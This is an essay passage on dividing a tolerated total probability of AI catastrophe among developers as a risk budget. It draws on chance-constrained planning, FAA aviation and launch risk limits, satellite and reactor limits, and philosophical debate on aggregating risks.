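The guarantee covers only the catastrophes that someone has assessed and counted against a share. If a catastrophe needs the systems of two companies, at least one of them has to count it. The regulator could also hold back part of the total, say 0.2 percentage points, for dangers that nobody has assessed. Each developer's share would then be 0.008 per cent a year.

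### Joint and separate chance constraints

In engineering, a joint chance constraint limits the probability that at least one of several bad events happens. A separate chance constraint limits the probability of a single event. Caps on individual developers are separate constraints, while the tolerated total is a joint one. Power grid operators face the same choice between joint and separate constraints when they try to meet demand without overloading any line. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020) notes that joint constraints give a stronger guarantee of security.

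Joint constraints are hard to check directly, because the planner has to know how all the events behave together. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, avoid this difficulty when they plan routes for automated aircraft and spacecraft. They replace the joint constraint with separate ones whose limits add up to the total. If Δ (capital delta) is the total and δ₁ to δₙ are the shares:

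P(event i) ≤ δᵢ for every i, and δ₁ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ ⇒ P(at least one event) ≤ Δ

Each condition on the left involves a single event or a simple sum. A budget similarly lets a regulator assess one developer at a time without modelling how developers might fail together.

Meeting the separate limits guarantees meeting the total, but a plan can meet the total and still break the separate limits. Ono and colleagues measure this over-restriction by the gap between Δ and the true probability of failure. The gap is zero if no two failures can happen together, and (n − 1)/n of Δ if all n failures always happen together. For independent failures it is very small, and in their example a limit of 1 per cent gives a true probability of about 0.99 per cent. They expect the gap to be small in most planning problems, because an aircraft that hits one obstacle will not usually hit another. It may be closer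 to its maximum for AI developers, who share methods, errors and suppliers.

Dividing the total among years wastes almost none of it when the catastrophe can happen only once, because a catastrophe in year 3 rules out one in year 9. The waste comes from dividing the total among developers. If one flaw would make all five fail together, the total risk is 0.01 per cent a year instead of 0.05, and only 0.2 per cent over 20 years. A regulator that knew this could have allowed each developer five times as much risk.

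| Part of each developer's risk that all five share | Total over 20 years at 0.01% each a year | Largest yearly share that keeps the total at 1% | Total at that larger share if the failures are in fact independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Four-fifths | 0.36% | 0.028% | 2.7% |
| All | 0.2% | 0.05% | 4.9% |

The last column shows the danger of relaxing the shares on a mistaken belief about common causes. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* presents a method for relaxing them gradually, which estimates how often violations coincide, adjusts the plan, and repeats until the two agree. A grid operator can base that estimate on long records of demand and weather. A regulator has no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and so has good reason to keep the stricter shares.

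### Unequal shares

The guarantee depends only on the sum, so the shares need not be equal. Ono and colleagues illustrate this with a racing driver who wants the fastest route and will accept a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall at a corner shortens the route, but doing so on a straight does not. A good driver therefore takes most of the risk at the corner and leaves a wide margin everywhere else.

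The same reasoning can lower the cost of meeting a risk budget for AI. Suppose five developers share a budget of 0.05 per cent a year, and each developer's yearly spending on safety doubles whenever it halves its risk. If each is allowed 0.01 per cent, four of them spend $100 million each and the fifth, whose systems are harder to make safe, spends $1.6 billion, for a total of $2 billion. The cheapest division of the same 0.05 per cent gives the fifth developer 0.025 per cent and the others 0.00625 per cent each. The fifth then spends $640 million and the others $160 million each, for a total of $1.28 billion.

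This division gives half the budget to the developer that finds safety most expensive, perhaps because it is careless. It also gives every developer a reason to exaggerate its costs. An auction would reduce that temptation, because a developer would have to pay for a larger share. The racing driver bears the risk of the corner and enjoys the time saved, but an AI developer keeps the savings while the public bears most of the risk. A regulator might therefore give larger shares to work that benefits the public and ignore how much the developer saves.

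A planner can also set several risk totals. In one example from Ono and colleagues, the passengers of a small aircraft accept a 1 per cent chance of not reaching the planned places on time, but only a 0.0001 per cent chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. An AI regulator could likewise set one total for attacks that kill dozens of people and a far lower one for extinction, and divide each separately.

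### A running account of risk

The shares in a 20-year budget don't all have to be fixed at the start. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) applies this idea to controllers that keep revising their plans. Each share can be anything from zero to the whole total, as long as the shares together don't exceed the total.

For AI, the regulator would keep an account of the catastrophe risk still permitted. The balance would start at 1 per cent, and each year the regulator would subtract the hazards of all the developers. Unlike a yearly allowance, the balance would not reset after a year without a catastrophe.

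The guarantee still holds if the regulator changes the shares in response to events. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period equals the average, across all the ways events could unfold, of the total hazard incurred before any catastrophe. If that total never exceeds 1 per cent, however events unfold, the probability of catastrophe cannot exceed 1 per cent either.

Suppose the five developers each use 0.01 per cent a year for five years, according to their own estimates. The balance is then 0.75 per cent. New tests then show that one of them ran a risk of 0.2 per cent in one of those years. The regulator should correct the account, because otherwise a developer would gain by underestimating its risk. The correction deducts another 0.19 percentage points, leaving 0.56 per cent.

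The developer at fault has exceeded its share of the risk by 19 years' worth, and only 15 years remain. Even if it never runs another system, the other four must now share 0.56 points instead of the 0.6 they expected. An honest mistake by one company therefore tightens the limit for its rivals, so developers have a strong interest in one another's estimates.

The risk budget also has to end at some point. If the regulator sets another 1 per cent budget every 20 years, the total risk of catastrophe over a century can reach 4.9 per cent.

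### When a new developer enters

Under separate caps, a new developer brings its own allowance and the total goes up. Under a budget, somebody has to give up part of a share. Suppose a sixth developer enters after ten years, when the balance is 0.5 per cent and ten years remain:

0.5% ÷ (6 × 10) ≈ 0.0083% per developer per year

Each of the five existing developers loses a sixth of its yearly share, although none of them has done anything wrong. They can meet the new limit only by making their systems safer or running them less. A developer that has already published a model for anyone to download may be unable to do either for that model.

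The regulator could prepare for a newcomer by dividing the total among six developers from the start. Each developer would have 0.0083 per cent a year throughout, and a sixth of the budget would go unused if nobody entered. Or a newcomer could buy a share from an existing developer. The total would stay the same, but the existing developers could keep competitors out by refusing to sell.

Equal shares also revive the incentive to split. If one of the five companies divides itself into two, it receives two of six shares, and its part of the budget rises from 20 to 33 per cent. The total does not change, so the public is no worse off, but the other four developers' shares shrink. They therefore have good reason to insist that the regulator treat companies under common control as one.

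### One target for a whole aircraft

Aviation has used a divided total for decades. The usual starting point is a target of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how designers get from there to a limit for each fault. They assume that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each may have a probability of at most:

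10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of 100 is a working assumption. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, the sum would be three times the target. A budget for AI could miss its target in the same way if the regulator miscounted the developers.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft and commercial rockets, keeps the value of 10⁻⁹ in its guidance for large aircraft. Its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the agency's probability values to the Concorde programme. The circular adds that these values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations" and that meeting 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. The agency therefore uses the number as an aid to engineering judgement and does not treat the resulting sum as a forecast of accidents.

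Designers divide the risk again within each failure condition, because several combinations of faults can lead to the same failure. A worked example in the circular lists seven combinations for a 2.5-hour flight. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within the limit. Three of the seven still fail the FAA's other tests, which apply when one fault could stay hidden for more than one flight. The chance that the hidden fault is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, the chance of a further fault that would cause the failure must be about 1 in 100,000 per hour or less.

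These extra tests prevent a designer from meeting the total by relying almost entirely on one safeguard. An AI developer could also rely on one safeguard, for instance by leaving a model extremely dangerous and claiming that its filter almost never fails. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule, limiting how much of the risk reduction can come from any single safeguard.

The FAA also asks designers to check whether faults are independent. Designers look for equipment installed close together, outside events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and shared errors in design or maintenance. This matters because they multiply the probabilities of two faults when they claim that both must occur together to cause a failure. The union bound still holds when failures share a cause, but the individual probabilities it adds may be far too low.

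In aviation, the manufacturer assesses each system and then the aircraft as a whole, and the regulator reviews the result before passengers fly. Rival AI developers have no equivalent of the manufacturer to assess their combined risk.

### Launches and re-entries

The American launch rule described at the start replaced three limits with one. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) states these limits as expected casualties, the average number of people killed or seriously injured per launch, rather than as probabilities of disaster. So one accident with ten casualties counts the same as ten accidents with one each.

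The FAA raised the limit from a combined 90 millionths of a casualty to 100, and raised it further in effect by rounding the result to one significant figure. An estimate of 149 millionths rounds to 1 × 10⁻⁴, so the launch passes. The agency expected the change to save companies and the government between $8.3 million and $16.7 million in paperwork for waivers. It relied partly on the US Air Force, which had carried out more than 5,000 launches under the old limit before deciding that a higher one was safe, but AI regulators have no such record to draw on.

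In the same rule, the agency gave launch and re-entry a separate budget each. Before then, a mission that did both could fail even though every part of it was below the limit. In 2010 the FAA assessed the launch of a Falcon 9 rocket and the return of its Dragon capsule:

| Part of the mission | Expected casualties, in millionths |
|---|---|
| Launch of Falcon 9 | 19 |
| Normal re-entry of Dragon | 7 |
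| Failed attempt at re-entry | 21 |
| Whole mission | 47 |
| Limit for the whole mission | 30 |

SpaceX, which built both vehicles, had to apply for a waiver. The same figures would easily meet the 2016 rule, which allows up to 100 millionths each for launch and re-entry. The FAA reasoned that launch and re-entry are separate events, and that a single limit made the re-entry calculation depend needlessly on the chance of a failed launch.

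ACTA, a company that commented on the rule, pointed out a gap between the two budgets. A spacecraft that breaks down after reaching orbit never begins its planned re-entry but eventually falls to Earth anyway. The FAA agreed that neither budget counts this risk and replied that the law lets it license only deliberate re-entries. A budget for AI could have a similar gap if, for example, one law covered a model's training, another covered its release, and nobody counted the risk of the model being stolen in between.

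The FAA kept a single limit for suborbital flights because no one has a chance to reconsider between launch and re-entry. SpaceX later wanted to fly its Starship rocket almost to orbit. The FAA classed these flights as suborbital, so one limit covered the whole flight, and SpaceX asked for two limits instead. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* (2024) allows 100 millionths for the later part of the flight and 200 millionths for the whole flight, and requires the planned route to keep debris over the open Indian Ocean.

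That decision may have been justified, since an almost orbital flight resembles an orbital one, but it doubled the permitted risk by treating one flight more like two. An AI company could ask for the same by arguing that two stages of one project deserve two shares.

### Limits on each satellite or reactor

The launch budget applies to each launch, so the yearly total depends on how often rockets fly. Satellites show how far such totals can grow. Standard practice for US government missions is to keep the chance that a falling satellite injures or kills someone below 1 in 10,000. That limit made sense when few satellites came down each year. Suppose a company runs 10,000 satellites and replaces each of them every five years. About 2,000 then fall each year, and if all are exactly at the limit:

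expected casualties = 2,000 × 0.0001 = 0.2 a year

P(at least one casualty in a year) = 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

Someone would be hurt or killed about once every five years, even though every satellite met the standard. A limit on the whole constellation's risk would shrink each satellite's share as the company launched more.

Nuclear limits also commonly apply to each reactor or plant. If each of 400 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident per year, the chance of at least one accident across the fleet would be about 4 per cent per year. Reactors at one site can also fail from a common cause, as in 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. A budget based only on the probability of at least one accident would leave out the extra harm when several reactors fail together.

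Limits per plant are easier to defend when they cover the risk to one person. The British limits that Koessler and colleagues cite apply to the risk of death for a member of the public. A person living near one plant faces little extra danger from another several hundred kilometres away, so building more plants does not necessarily raise anyone's risk above the limit. But someone living near three plants, each at the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, would face a risk of up to 3 in 10,000 a year.

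### Whether risks that are permitted singly should be permitted together

Philosophers have debated whether one can coherently permit each of several risky acts but forbid doing them all. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raise this question for people who hold that killing an innocent person is always wrong. Since nobody can be certain who is innocent, such a person needs to set a probability of innocence above which killing is forbidden.

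They imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop him is to shoot him. Shooting him is permissible if he means to kill them, but not if he is innocent. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent, and there is a 4 per cent chance that he is innocent. The shot is then permissible. A second skier, with the same independent chance of being innocent, threatens another ten people, and shooting him is permissible too. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is 7.84 per cent, which is above the threshold. The theory permits each shot but forbids the pair. (The percentages are illustrative, and match those of the two loans.)

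Jackson and Smith think this is a serious problem for the theory, because it seems that someone who is allowed to do each of two things should be allowed to do both. One response is to drop thresholds and weigh probabilities against benefits, as a planner who maximises expected value would.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008). On their view, a person who believes in rights should ask what can be justified to each individual separately. Each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being an innocent victim, whether or not the other is shot. Nobody faces a 7.84 per cent chance, so nobody has a complaint based on that figure. Both shots are therefore permissible, which removes the contradiction.

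This reply depends on the two shots threatening different people. It fits the two nuclear plants at opposite ends of a country, but AI developers that could each cause a global catastrophe endanger the same people. If five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, each person faces a 4.9 per cent chance of death. Because each person bears all five risks, what has to be justified to each of them is the combined risk. When everyone is exposed to every developer, the reply that removes the problem for the skiers therefore supports setting a total.

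A developer might still object that it is responsible for only one of the five risks. In Jackson and Smith's case one person fires both shots, whereas no single company runs all five systems. That objection may protect the company from blame, but it doesn't excuse a government that licenses all five. Its decisions expose the same citizens to all five risks, so it can reasonably be asked to justify the combined effect.

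For harms that fall on separate groups, a regulator can use both ways of counting. The FAA limits the expected casualties from a launch across the whole public, and also limits the risk to any one person to about one in a million, per hazard or per mission depending on the vehicle. The personal limit prevents a company from concentrating the danger on a few people near the launch site. The collective limit restricts the total even if the danger to each person is tiny.

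Another way to avoid adding up risks is to treat the small ones as negligible. In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson argue against rules that let people ignore a risk if its probability is low enough. Suppose an act is certain to kill exactly one of a million people, each equally likely to be the victim. Each person's risk is one in a million, so someone who treated every such risk as negligible would ignore a certain death.

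The obvious solution is to combine related risks before deciding whether they are negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that ordinary people have too little information and time to apply such a rule. A regulator that keeps a running total of the risks it has permitted is in a somewhat better position, since combining risks is its job. It can permit a developer's 0.01 per cent risk without calling it negligible, provided the total stays within a fixed limit, and refuse the same risk once that limit has been reached.

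A budget leaves part of the original puzzle unsolved. A government might tolerate a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI, another 1 per cent from laboratories that study dangerous viruses, and another from nuclear weapons. Each risk could be acceptable by itself while the sum was not. The same people bear all three, so the argument for adding up the developers' risks also applies here, and it has no natural stopping point until every serious danger is included.

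### Who would set and enforce a total for AI

No public body has set a tolerated total for AI. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable. They describe three judgements involved in setting that level: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty in both. They say public consultation can inform these judgements and cite the US nuclear regulator as a precedent.

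At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments said they intended to identify thresholds at which the risk from AI models or systems would be severe without suitable precautions. The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Act requires that both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk of the system be acceptable. The overall requirement covers the total risk across hazards, much like the one for rocket launches, but only for one system at a time.

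The risk-management process that Ziosi and colleagues survey likewise starts with an organisation's own scope, objectives and criteria for acceptable risk. A company can therefore follow every step without considering how much of the total acceptable risk its rivals have already used.

In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic writes that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It suggests that third parties should govern all relevant frontier developers, decide which of them must make a case for the safety of their systems, and judge whether each case is good enough. It also suggests that countries should harmonise their standards of evidence so that they don't compete by lowering them. Until governments act, auditors or standards bodies could do some of this through voluntary schemes.

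Such a body would have most of the information that a budget needs. But under this proposal it would judge whether each developer had made "a strong argument", and those judgments can't be added up into a total risk. To enforce a total, the body would have to turn each argument into a probability, and Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Years without a catastrophe would be little evidence of whose estimate was right, so the body would have to rely on near misses, inspections and tests of individual safeguards. The policy also favours sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A budget could do this by giving them one shared portion of the total, which they would use without filing separate analyses.

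Open-weight models, which anyone can download, create another difficulty because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. Counting their risk year by year would therefore serve no purpose, and the regulator would have to count all the future risk at release. If a model creates a 0.002 per cent risk of catastrophic misuse every year, releasing it at the start of the 20 years uses 0.04 per cent, or four years of one developer's share. Releasing it in the final year uses only 0.002 per cent, because the remaining risk falls after the 20 years end. The regulator would need to count those later years too, or developers would have a reason to wait.

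Foreign developers may refuse to take part. Suppose a national regulator wants to keep the total at 1 per cent and estimates that developers outside its control will add 0.6 percentage points over the 20 years. Its own five developers then have 0.4 points to share, or 0.004 per cent each per year. If the outside developers add more than 1 point, the regulator cannot meet the 1 per cent total even if all five of its own stop work.

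The regulator could then limit only the risk from developers it controls, and its citizens would still be exposed to the rest. Stopping its own developers could raise the total if they would otherwise have built defences or influenced the standards that others follow. It could also lower the total by slowing the race or denying foreign companies models to copy. The regulator therefore needs to estimate both how dangerous outsiders are and how they would respond before it can say how much risk its own developers may take.
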